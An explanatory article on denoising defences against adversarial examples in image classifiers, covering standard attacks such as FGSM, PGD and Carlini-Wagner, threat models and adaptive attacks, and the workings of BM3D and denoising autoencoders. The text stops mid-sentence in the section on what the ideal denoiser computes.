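# BM3D and denoising autoencoders as defences against adversarial examples

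## What is a denoising defence, and what is it meant to stop?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "cat". Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks. In 2013, two research groups independently worked out how to compute small changes to an input that make such a network return the wrong label, according to the US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). People often cannot see the change. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation.

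A denoising defence is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation from an image before the image reaches the classifier. It does this by passing every image through a denoiser first. The denoiser may be a hand-designed filter, such as BM3D, a 2007 method for removing random noise from images. Or it may be a denoising autoencoder, a neural network trained to rebuild clean images from corrupted copies.

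### How small is a small change?

A picture x is stored as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The classifier f computes a raw score, or logit, for every label, converts the logits into probabilities, and returns the most probable label. If y is the correct label and δ is the attacker's change, then x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example when f returns a label other than y and δ stays within an agreed limit ε, the perturbation budget. The attacker accepts any wrong label in an untargeted attack but wants a specific one in a targeted attack, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign.

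Measuring δ takes a norm, a rule that turns a long list of changes into one number. Two norms dominate the literature:

- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean distance. An ℓ2 budget allows a large change in a few places or a faint one everywhere.

An ordinary digital image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range from black to full brightness. The most common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 3% of that range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers hardened against attack, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives RobustBench's other settings as 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, a much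 larger set with a thousand classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by a little over two steps.

Some papers write the same ℓ∞ budget as 8 and others as 0.031. Some also divide ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels or by the size of the image, so the same ε may mean quite different things in different papers.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple arithmetic explanation of why such faint changes matter. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who changes every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n even though each input changes by only ε, and n is about 150,000 for a small colour photograph.

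These norms don't capture everything a real attacker might do. Rotating an image slightly, for example, produces a large ℓ2 distance but makes little difference to a human viewer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that a system that resists small ℓp changes may still fail in the real world. They defend testing against such changes because a system that fails even this test will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

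### Three standard attacks

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss L, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual attacks instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise L. To choose the adjustments, they use the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise L and the rate at which L would rise.

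**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Every value moves by exactly ε, up or down. This is crude and very cheap, and against an undefended network it can be devastating. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and saw it fall to 6.4% under FGSM. (The budget there was 0.3, far above 8/255, which is tolerable because the digits are nearly pure black and white.)

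**PGD**, projected gradient descent, repeats the step many times with a smaller stride α:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

If a step goes outside the budget, Proj moves the result back to the nearest point inside it. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, it can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM would overshoot. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point within the budget and, on CIFAR-10, took up to 20 steps of 2/255 each with a budget of 8/255.

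The **Carlini-Wagner attack** drops the fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, posed it as a minimisation over δ:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ), keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1

Here h compares logits. It is positive while another label scores higher than the attacker's target, and zero or below once the target is ahead. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and the attack finds a suitable value by repeated search. Another setting, κ, is the margin by which the target must win. Requiring a margin produces a larger perturbation that more often fools other networks too. Carlini and Wagner could force errors in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier of the time, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

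These attacks are old but still used. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests with all three at 8/255 and adds AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become the standard benchmark.

Two percentages summarise most experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Robust accuracy is meaningful only when the attack is specified. Mądry and colleagues defended a CIFAR-10 network by training it on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and reached 87.3% clean accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Each score is only an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because a stronger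 attack could lower it.

### Putting a denoiser in front

With a denoiser g, the system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) describe their defences in this form in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use it for a family of defences in which g(x) ≈ x, meaning that the cleaned picture stays close to the original.

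The denoiser has two jobs. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, a defence built on autoencoders, state them for what they call an ideal reformer: it should leave the classification of normal images alone, and it should move adversarial images close to normal ones. In symbols, with y the correct label:

- f(g(x)) = y for clean images that f already classified correctly;
- f(g(x + δ)) = y for every δ within the budget.

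A denoising defence has to remove adversarial perturbations while leaving clean images intact. Doing only one of these is trivial, since a denoiser that does nothing leaves clean images intact, and one that replaces every image with a flat grey square removes every perturbation. Doing both is difficult because fine texture and a faint perturbation can be hard for a filter to separate, and the classifier may need the texture. To avoid blurring clean images, *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021) puts a detector before its BM3D filter and denoises only the images the detector flags.

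However, g need not restore the original picture exactly. Some of the perturbation can remain, as long as it is too weak to change the predicted class. The requirement that the second condition hold for every perturbation within the budget is much more demanding, because it includes those an attacker would choose only after learning that g exists.

Denoising defences were attractive partly because neither a filter nor an autoencoder requires any change to the classifier. Meng and Chen also trained their autoencoders only on normal images, so the defence was unlikely to overfit to a particular attack.

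BM3D is a fixed procedure that needs no training data and has a handful of settings, chiefly how strongly to filter. An autoencoder learns its behaviour from examples. People sometimes call both kinds of denoiser "classical", but autoencoders are classical only in being early and small. The one that Meng and Chen used to clean MNIST digits had five convolutional layers (layers that slide small learned filters across the image) with at most three filters each, compared with 32 or 64 per layer in the classifier it protected. An autoencoder is differentiable from end to end, so an attacker can compute gradients through it directly, while BM3D includes steps that give no useful gradient.

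### What the attacker knows

How much an attacker knows about a network can matter as much as which attack they use. Seven-step PGD cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% when the attacker computed gradients on that network. When the attacker instead computed gradients on an ordinarily trained version and used the resulting images against the defended network, its accuracy was 86.0%, just below its accuracy on clean images.

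Researchers sort attackers into three classes. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the system returns when queried. Grey-box attackers fall between the two, and NIST describes them as a range with no single definition. This vagueness is a problem for denoising defences because the system has two parts, a denoiser and a classifier, and an attacker may know one without the other.

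| Knows about the classifier | Knows about the denoiser | Term in Kherchouche and colleagues | Term in Meng and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| only its outputs | nothing | black-box | (not considered) |
| everything | nothing, not even that it exists | grey-box | black-box |
| everything | everything except its parameters | (not considered) | grey-box |
| everything | everything | white-box | white-box |

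Guo and colleagues, like Kherchouche and colleagues, use "grey-box" for an attacker who has the classifier but is unaware of the defence. Meng and Chen would call that attacker black-box, and *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a clearer word, "oblivious". Meng and Chen's grey-box attacker knows the defence's design but not its learned weights. A high grey-box score may therefore mean that a defence held against someone who knew its design, or only that it held against someone who didn't know it existed, which is a far weaker result. Meng and Chen's sense of the term barely applies to BM3D, because the algorithm is public and has no learned weights to hide.

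### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed against a specific defence. In the basic version for a denoising defence, the attacker replaces L(f(x), y) in the formulas above with L(f(g(x)), y) to search for images that remain adversarial after cleaning. If the denoiser is an autoencoder, the attacker can compute the gradients directly. If it is a filter without a useful gradient, the attacker needs a workaround such as BPDA, which runs the real filter forwards but substitutes a differentiable function when computing gradients.

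In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The attack is also adaptive if the attacker uses that knowledge to design it, but an experimenter with full access can still run an off-the-shelf attack that ignores part of the system.

The reason for judging security this way is that an oblivious attacker optimises against f alone, while the defended system is f(g(x)). If the attack fails, g may remove adversarial perturbations in general, or it may only shift each image away from the one point the attacker found, when other points just as close to the original would have worked. Only an attack on the combined function can distinguish these cases. Meng and Chen conceded that the denoiser and classifier in their own defence together form a new classifier, which an attacker with full knowledge can attack with the same methods as the old one.

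One objection is that this attacker is unrealistically strong. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, and it cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the real attackers used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. That evidence is relevant to a company deciding whether a filter is worth its running cost.

Stopping attackers who don't know about the filter is weak support for a claim of security. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The presence of a well-known filter meets neither condition. They consider tests against unaware attackers a bare minimum, useful mainly for exposing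 defences that fail even there.

Later evidence supports the strict standard. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that the share of new defences tested adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then used better-designed attacks to break all thirteen recent defences they examined, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests. An adaptive test therefore does not guarantee that a defence is robust, since the test is only as good as its author's effort to defeat the defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that defences are still being proposed and then broken, and *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls even the "toy" problem of small ℓp perturbations largely unsolved.

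## How does the BM3D filter separate an image from noise?

Dabov, Foi and colleagues (2007), in *Image Denoising by Sparse 3-D Transform-Domain Collaborative Filtering*, built BM3D to clean grainy photographs, and attackers played no part in its design. They treat a noisy picture as the true picture plus random error:

v(i) = u(i) + η(i)

Here i is a pixel position, u(i) is the true brightness there and v(i) is the brightness in the noisy file. The error η(i) is drawn independently at each pixel from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On the 0-to-255 brightness scale, σ = 25 is about a tenth of the full range. The filter takes σ as an input, so someone has to know or estimate it first.

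Real cameras fit this model only roughly. A sensor counts photons, and the count fluctuates by about the square root of its size, so bright areas are noisier than dark ones (Buades, Coll and Morel, 2010, *Image Denoising Methods. A New Nonlocal Principle*).

Recovering u from v requires an assumption about what pictures look like. BM3D relies mainly on repetition. A brick wall, a striped scarf or the edge of a roof contains many small blocks that look nearly alike, while the noise on each block is different. Blurring relies instead on pictures being smooth and noise being jagged. Buades and colleagues call a separation based on smoothness alone hazardous, because many fine structures in photographs vary as quickly as noise does, and noise has slowly varying components too.

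### Two older methods

Repetition was already the basis of non-local means, which Buades, Coll and Morel introduced in 2005. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of other pixels whose surroundings look similar:

û(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) · v(j), where w(i, j) = exp(−‖v(Nᵢ) − v(Nⱼ)‖² / h²) / Z(i)

Nᵢ is a small window around pixel i, typically 7×7. The setting h controls how quickly the weight falls as two windows become less alike, and Z(i) makes the weights add up to 1. In principle j ranges over the whole picture, but Buades and colleagues searched only a 21×21 region around each pixel.

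Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. The plain average of sixteen readings of the same brightness has a quarter of the noise of one reading. However, blocks in a real photograph are rarely identical, and averaging them pulls each towards the others. Dabov and colleagues warn that this bias can become the largest part of the remaining error.

BM3D also builds on transform thresholding. A transform such as the discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes an 8×8 block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, ranging from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient, which is the amount of that pattern in the block. A typical block of a photograph needs only a few large coefficients, a property called sparsity. Noise, by contrast, spreads evenly over all the coefficients if it has covariance σ²I and the transform T is orthonormal, meaning that its patterns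 have unit length and are at right angles to each other. The transformed noise then has covariance T(σ²I)Tᵀ = σ²I, so the noise in every coefficient has the same variance, σ². *BMND* (Duhme, Schiefelbein and colleagues, 2026), which generalises BM3D to data of any dimension, gives this short proof.

So the large coefficients are mostly picture and the small ones are mostly noise. Hard thresholding deletes the small ones and leaves the rest untouched:

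γ(c) = c if |c| > λσ, and γ(c) = 0 otherwise

The inverse transform then turns the remaining coefficients back into pixels. The result depends on how well the chosen patterns suit the block. According to Dabov and colleagues, the DCT represents sharp edges poorly, wavelets (short, localised patterns) handle textures and smooth shading poorly, and no fixed two-dimensional transform gives a sparse representation of everything in a natural image.

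BM3D combines non-local means with thresholding. Like non-local means, it finds similar blocks, but it then thresholds the whole stack of blocks together instead of averaging them. It does this in two passes over the image.

### The first pass

BM3D works through the picture in steps of three pixels, across and down, and takes the 8×8 block at each stop as a reference block P. It compares P with other blocks Q in the neighbourhood by their mean squared difference:

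d(P, Q) = ‖P − Q‖² / 64

Blocks with a distance of at most 2,500 count as similar. This limit allows a typical difference of 50 grey levels per pixel, which leaves room for the distance that noise adds. Two blocks with identical content and independent noise are 2σ² apart on average, or 1,250 at σ = 25. Buades and colleagues show that noise adds the same 2σ² to every comparison in expectation, so it doesn't change which blocks are closest on average. Duhme and colleagues justify using squared distance on the grounds that, under Gaussian noise, the candidate with the smallest squared distance is also the one most likely to share the reference block's clean content.

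BM3D keeps the 16 closest blocks at most, counting P itself, and stacks them into a three-dimensional array, the group G. (If fewer qualify, it rounds the number down to a power of two to suit the next step.) It then applies a 3-D transform in two parts, first a 2-D transform on each block and then a 1-D transform along the stack. After thresholding the coefficients, it reverses the transform:

Ĝ = T⁻¹( γ( T(G) ) )

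Dabov and colleagues call this collaborative filtering. It produces a separate estimate for each block in the group, and these estimates can differ. BM3D then returns each cleaned block to its original position in the image.

These blocks overlap heavily. With full groups and a step of three, the filter produces 16 × 64 = 1,024 pixel estimates for every nine pixels of the picture, or about 114 estimates per pixel on average. The last step of the pass, aggregation, merges them by weighted averaging:

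û_basic(i) = Σ w_P · û_{Q,P}(i) / Σ w_P

Both sums run over every group P and every block Q in it that covers pixel i, and û_{Q,P}(i) is the estimate that block Q provides there. The weight w_P is 1/N_P, where N_P is the number of coefficients in that group that survived the threshold. Each surviving coefficient still contains noise of variance σ², so a group that kept many coefficients is noisier and gets a smaller weight. Near an edge, this gives estimates from the flat area beside it more weight than those from blocks that straddle it, which reduces the faint ripples that thresholding tends to leave there.

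### Why a group is easier to clean than a block

Consider a single pixel position in four matched blocks, and leave out the 2-D transform. Suppose the four noisy values are 101, 99, 103 and 97, and σ is 3. Dabov and colleagues use the Haar transform along the stack, which for four values a, b, c and d computes these coefficients:

- (a + b + c + d) / 2 = 200
- (a + b − c − d) / 2 = 0
- (a − b) / √2 ≈ 1.4
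- (c − d) / √2 ≈ 4.2

The usual threshold is 2.7σ, which is 8.1 here. Only the 200 exceeds it, so the other coefficients are set to zero, and the inverse transform gives the pixel in each of the four blocks the value 200 / 2 = 100.

A plain average would have given the same result. The two methods differ when one block really is unlike the others. If the last value is changed to 137, the coefficients become 220, −20, 1.4 and −24.0. Three of them now exceed the threshold in magnitude, and the inverse transform returns 100, 100, 103 and 137. The filter has smoothed the first pair and preserved the outlying value, whereas an average would have set all four pixels to 110.

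Grouping similar blocks strengthens the pattern they share relative to the noise. In the example, four blocks that each contain 100 produce a first coefficient of 200, which is √4 times as large. A pattern of strength c shared by n identical blocks becomes one coefficient of strength √n · c, while the noise in that coefficient still has standard deviation σ. A faint detail of strength σ would fall below the threshold in a single block, but across 16 matching blocks it becomes 4σ and exceeds the threshold.

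Dabov and colleagues make the same argument by counting coefficients. If each of n similar blocks needs about α large coefficients, filtering the blocks separately means keeping nα. The transform along the stack merges the coefficients the blocks share, so about α are enough for the whole group. For example, a group of 16 blocks might have 1,024 coefficients in total, with 10 large ones in each block. Separate filtering keeps 160 coefficients, whose noise has a total variance of 160σ². Joint filtering keeps about 10, with a total noise variance of about 10σ². Both methods also keep some coefficients that contain only noise, because a Gaussian draw exceeds the 2.7σ threshold in magnitude about 7 times in 1,000. Averaging overlapping blocks has to reduce the effect of these noise coefficients.

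This calculation makes two simplifications. First, it treats the errors of the blocks in a group as independent, although blocks may overlap and share noisy pixels. Dabov and colleagues allow the overlap but ignore the resulting correlations, because accounting for them would take too much computation. Second, it treats the group as fixed, although BM3D chooses the blocks by comparing them in the noisy picture and may choose one partly because its noise happens to resemble the reference block's. Duhme and colleagues note that an exact analysis would need the distribution of the noise given the outcome of the matching, but they too treat the group as fixed.

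### The second pass

The first pass produces a complete, cleaner picture called the basic estimate. BM3D then starts again from the original noisy picture, using the basic estimate as a guide in two places.

In its second stage, BM3D repeats the block matching but measures distances in the basic estimate. Most of the noise is now gone, so the distances are closer to the true ones and the matching limit can be stricter, at 400, or a typical difference of 20 grey levels. BM3D then builds two groups from the same positions, one with blocks from the basic estimate and one with the original noisy blocks.

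It then filters the noisy group by scaling its coefficients, where the first pass either kept or deleted them. Suppose a coefficient has true value X and noise of variance σ², and the filter multiplies the noisy value by a factor a. The expected squared error is

(1 − a)² X² + a² σ²

The first term is the damage to the picture and the second is the noise that gets through. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best factor:

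a = X² / (X² + σ²)

Wiener shrinkage keeps 90% of a coefficient whose true value is 3σ, half of one at σ, and about 8% of one at 0.3σ. The true values are unknown, so BM3D substitutes the corresponding coefficients of the basic estimate. After the inverse transform, it aggregates the blocks as before, with a weight of one over the sum of the squared shrinkage factors.

Dabov and colleagues add the extra pass because matching on a cleaner image produces better groups, and because shrinkage guided by an estimate of the true signal is more accurate than a simple cut-off.

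### Usual settings and colour pictures

Lebrun (2012), in *An Analysis and Implementation of the BM3D Image Denoising Method*, rebuilt the algorithm, varied its settings one at a time and largely confirmed the original choices. For noise up to σ = 40 they are as follows, with Lebrun's search window:

| Setting | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Block size | 8×8 pixels | 8×8 pixels |
| Largest group | 16 blocks | 32 blocks |
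| Distance limit | 2,500 | 400 |
| Step between reference blocks | 3 pixels | 3 pixels |
| Search window | 39×39 pixels | 39×39 pixels |
| Filtering | delete coefficients up to 2.7σ | Wiener shrinkage |

At σ = 40, the noise alone adds 3,200 to the average distance between blocks, so even blocks with identical content would usually exceed the limit of 2,500. For noise above σ = 40, Dabov and colleagues raise the limit to 5,000, use larger blocks and threshold each block's coefficients before comparing it with others.

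BM3D first converts a colour image's red, green and blue channels into one luminance channel, which holds overall brightness, and two chrominance channels, which hold colour differences. It matches blocks on luminance only, then filters each channel separately using the same block positions. Matches are most reliable in luminance because it contains most of the edges and textures and has the best signal-to-noise ratio. The method assumes that two blocks with similar luminance also have similar colours. Dabov and colleagues measured an improvement of 0.3 to 0.8 decibels over filtering red, green and blue independently. Matching takes about half the running time, so doing it once instead of three times also saves about a third of the computation.

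### How much noise does it remove?

Decibel figures like these refer to the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, the usual score for denoisers. It compares a picture with the clean original through the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference per pixel:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

Higher is better. An increase of 6 decibels (dB) halves the RMSE, and an increase of 20 dB divides it by ten.

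In the best-known demonstration of BM3D, Dabov and colleagues added noise with σ = 25 to House, a standard grey test photograph. Filtering raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 20.18 dB to 32.86 dB. The typical error fell from 25 grey levels to about 5.8, which reduced the mean squared error by roughly 95%.

House suits BM3D because its plain walls and long straight edges provide many matching blocks. Tampere University's BM3D web page, *Image and video denoising by sparse 3D transform-domain collaborative filtering*, lists results for eleven greyscale images, and the lowest score at σ = 25 is 27.70 dB, for a fingerprint. The gain also shrinks when there is less noise. At σ = 5, BM3D raised House from 34.16 to 39.83 dB and the fingerprint only to 36.51 dB.

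The page's colour results also show a sharp drop in quality when matching begins to fail. The result for the colour House image falls from 31.58 to 30.60 dB between σ = 35 and σ = 40, but by only 0.13 dB more between σ = 40 and σ = 50, where the settings for strong noise apply. Dabov and colleagues saw a similar drop near σ = 40 on grey images and attributed it to wrong groupings.

Lebrun's tests indicate how much each part of the algorithm contributes:

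- Thresholding a group beats averaging it. At σ = 20, replacing the threshold with a plain average along the stack lowered the score from 31.41 to 29.54 dB.
- In another test at σ = 20, the first pass alone scored 33.65 dB and the Wiener pass raised this to 34.27. Using hard thresholding again in the second pass made the result worse than stopping after the first, at 32.75 dB.
- Guiding the Wiener filter with the true clean picture, which is possible only in an experiment, gave 36.99 dB. The second pass could therefore improve a good deal if it had a better basic estimate.
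- Of the four thresholds Lebrun compared, 2.7σ scored best or joint best at every noise level. At σ = 20, moving it to 2.5σ or 3.2σ cost 0.09 and 0.15 dB. Lebrun counts this as a strong influence and concludes that the threshold needs careful choice.

The choice of 2-D transform matters little. Dabov and colleagues tried a transform whose patterns were all random except for one constant pattern, and lost only 0.1 to 0.4 dB. They conclude that similarity between blocks matters much more to the filter than structure within each block. This fits the square-root argument above, because the constant pattern along the stack accounts for most of the separation between image and noise.

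For some years BM3D looked hard to beat. Lebrun, Colom and colleagues discuss estimates in *Secrets of image denoising cuisine* that put it very close to the best possible result for its class of method. Those estimates covered only filters that clean a pixel using the block around it and the statistics of blocks in general. Neural networks have since passed BM3D. *ATD* (2026), which presents a transformer network for image restoration, reports 29.56 dB against BM3D's 28.57 on BSD68, a standard set of grey photographs, at σ = 25, or about 11% less error. Even a small network with 786,000 parameters consistently beats BM3D in *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising* (2026). BM3D remains a common baseline, and Tampere University was still releasing new versions of the software in 2025.

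PSNR also fails to capture some of BM3D's flaws. Lebrun found that the filter often flattens very fine texture, particularly skin, and suggests adding a little noise back to restore the grain. Above σ = 30, it leaves many visible artefacts. None of these scores measures whether a classifier still recognises the picture, or how the filter treats an adversarial perturbation, which need not look like independent Gaussian noise.

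### Where the output jumps

If the groups and the set of surviving coefficients stay fixed, every output pixel of BM3D's first pass is a weighted sum of input pixels. Selecting which blocks to group and which coefficients to keep complicates this, because both selections depend on the input and are all-or-nothing.

Thresholding can magnify small changes in the input. If the last two values in the four-block example are changed to 105.7 and 94.3, their difference gives a coefficient of 8.06, just under the threshold of 8.1, and all four pixels come back as 100. If they are changed to 105.8 and 94.2 instead, the coefficient is 8.20, which is kept, and the outputs are 100, 100, 105.8 and 94.2. Changing two inputs by a tenth of a grey level has moved two outputs by almost six levels. Aggregation reduces these jumps by averaging many estimates for each pixel, but it doesn't remove them.

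Block selection works the same way. If a small change makes the seventeenth-closest block closer than the sixteenth, it replaces that block in the group, with all 64 of its pixels. A block can also cross the distance limit, and because BM3D rounds group sizes down to a power of two, losing one block from a group of 16 leaves only 8.

The Wiener formula is smooth because σ² keeps its denominator above zero. The second pass can still change abruptly with a small change in the input, because it takes its shrinkage factors from the basic estimate, which can itself change abruptly, and because it selects blocks again.

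The threshold matters to anyone who wants a gradient through the filter, such as an attacker. The slope of γ is one above the threshold and zero below it, where a small change in the coefficient has no effect on the output. A program that differentiates BM3D with its decisions frozen will get the correct gradient for that set of groups and coefficients, but the gradient won't include how changing a pixel might alter those decisions.

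Designers can smooth out some of these jumps. Soft thresholding, which Buades and colleagues describe alongside hard thresholding, sets small coefficients to zero and moves the rest towards zero by the amount of the threshold, so the output no longer jumps at the threshold. Block selection is harder to smooth. *Neural Nearest Neighbors Networks* (2018) replaced the strict choice of nearest neighbours with a continuous approximation, so that gradients could pass through the distances used for matching. *Deep Unfolded BM3D* (Basim, Unal and colleagues, 2025), a trainable version for medical scans, replaced the thresholding with a small neural network and left block matching and aggregation as fixed operations. Training adjusts only the network's weights, so it doesn't need to differentiate the choice of blocks.

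## How does a denoising autoencoder learn to remove noise?

A denoising autoencoder learns its rules through training, whereas people wrote the rules that BM3D applies. During training, a program damages clean pictures at random and adjusts a neural network until the network can repair them. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues introduced the method under that name in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008), though they trace the idea of denoising with autoencoders back to 1987. They trained the network to repair damage so that it would learn useful features of its inputs, not to build a competitive image denoiser.

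### Encoder, decoder and loss

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into a code h, a list of m numbers. The decoder turns the code back into a list of n numbers, the reconstruction z:

h = s(Wx + b)

z = s(W′h + b′)

W and W′ are tables of weights, b and b′ are offsets, and s is the sigmoid, a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise a reconstruction loss, which measures how far z is from x. The usual choice is the squared error ‖x − z‖². For pictures that are nearly pure black and white, such as MNIST digits, Vincent and colleagues used cross-entropy:

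−Σₖ [ xₖ log zₖ + (1 − xₖ) log(1 − zₖ) ]

This treats each zₖ as the probability that pixel k is fully on.

An ordinary autoencoder whose code is at least as long as its input can reconstruct the input perfectly by copying it, without learning anything. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck, which makes the code length m smaller than the input length n and forces the network to discard some information. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, note that a bottleneck network with squared error and no squashing function essentially performs principal component analysis. It keeps the m directions in which the data vary most and discards the others.

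A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input x̃, but its loss compares the output with the clean x. Copying the input is penalised because it leaves the corruption in place, so the network doesn't need a bottleneck to prevent it. In most of the 2008 experiments, the best networks had a first code of about 2,000 numbers for a digit of 784 pixels.

### The training loop

Write g(x̃) for the output of the whole network. Training repeats these steps:

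1. Take a clean picture x from the training set.
2. Draw a random corruption and apply it to get x̃.
3. Run x̃ through the encoder and decoder to get g(x̃).
4. Compute the loss between g(x̃) and the clean x.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

In Fleuret's course notes, *Denoising autoencoders*, steps 2 to 5 take six lines of code. The program draws a new corruption each time it uses a picture, so the network can't memorise one repair per picture, and the supply of training pairs is practically unlimited. Training needs no labels, so the loop contains no classifier. The loss penalises wrong pixels whether or not they matter for telling a 3 from an 8.

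Vincent and colleagues tried three kinds of corruption:

- **Gaussian noise** changes every value, as in the noise model behind BM3D.
- **Masking noise** sets a random fraction ν of the values to 0.
- **Salt-and-pepper noise** sets a random fraction ν of the values to the minimum or the maximum, by the toss of a coin.

Masking and salt-and-pepper noise erase some pixels and leave the rest unchanged. The network can restore a lost pixel only by inferring it from the surviving ones, so it has to learn how pixels depend on each other. Gaussian noise, by contrast, leaves some information in every pixel.

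The amount of corruption affects what the network learns. Vincent and colleagues trained several networks on MNIST from the same random starting weights, masking a different fraction of pixels for each. With no masking, most of the learned weight patterns looked random, apart from a few that responded to small blobs of ink. As the fraction rose, more of the patterns resembled pen strokes and parts of digits such as loops. This makes sense because repairing a badly damaged picture requires evidence from a wider area. On patches of natural scenes, training with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) produced edge detectors. Training an ordinary autoencoder with a penalty on large weights produced none at any of the ten penalty strengths they tried.

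Later denoising autoencoders have more layers, often convolutional ones, but the training loop is the same. In *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019) put such networks in front of a classifier and found that the type of corruption used in training still mattered. On one CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, a denoiser trained on salt-and-pepper noise restored the right label under five of six attacks, and one trained on Gaussian noise did so under three. On an MNIST digit, the Gaussian denoiser succeeded under four attacks and the salt-and-pepper denoiser under three. These two pictures illustrate the effect but are too few to guide the choice of corruption.

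### Two meanings of "stacked"

Vincent and colleagues used denoising autoencoders to pretrain a classifier. They trained one on pictures and kept only its encoder. They ran clean pictures through that encoder and trained a second denoising autoencoder on the resulting codes, so that it learned to repair damaged codes. After up to three rounds, they added an output layer and trained the whole stack of encoders on labelled examples.

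At the time, deep networks were hard to train from random starting weights, and this procedure provided better ones. On the hardest of ten test problems, rotated digits on photographic backgrounds, a three-layer stack had an error rate of 43.8%, compared with 51.9% for a stack of ordinary autoencoders. On plain MNIST, the error rates of 1.28% and 1.40% were too close to show which was better. The finished stack does no denoising, because inputs are corrupted only during training and the network no longer has the decoders it would need to output an image.

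The defence literature uses "stacked" differently. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) puts a complete autoencoder, including its decoder, in front of a classifier and calls the pair a stacked network. Only this arrangement, f(g(x)), is a denoising defence, and the accuracy gains reported in 2010 are not evidence that it works.

### The data manifold

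The usual explanation for why a network can tell noise from the underlying image is that natural images occupy a very thin region of the space of possible images, which researchers call the data manifold. An image with n values is a point in n-dimensional space, and almost none of that space contains anything recognisable. Tekalp (2026), in *Image Modeling*, gives the example of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel grid. If every pixel gets a random colour, the result almost certainly looks nothing like a photograph.

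*Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2020) describes this region near a single photograph. Slightly shifting, rotating, enlarging or brightening the photograph gives another natural image. These changes trace out a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. Random noise is not confined to this surface. If MNIST digits lay on a 20-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, on average about 97% of the squared length of Gaussian noise would point off the surface.

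On this view, a denoising autoencoder learns to move points back towards the manifold, moving distant points further. Vincent and colleagues call the manifold's existence an assumption, and Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli base it on "simple thought experiments". The assumption is plausible, but nobody can write down the manifold or check directly how far a given image lies from it.

### What the ideal denoiser computes

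The manifold picture suggests that the network looks for the nearest clean image. Under squared error it does something slightly different. Many clean pictures could have produced the same x̃, some more probably than others. If the network outputs a, its expected squared error is

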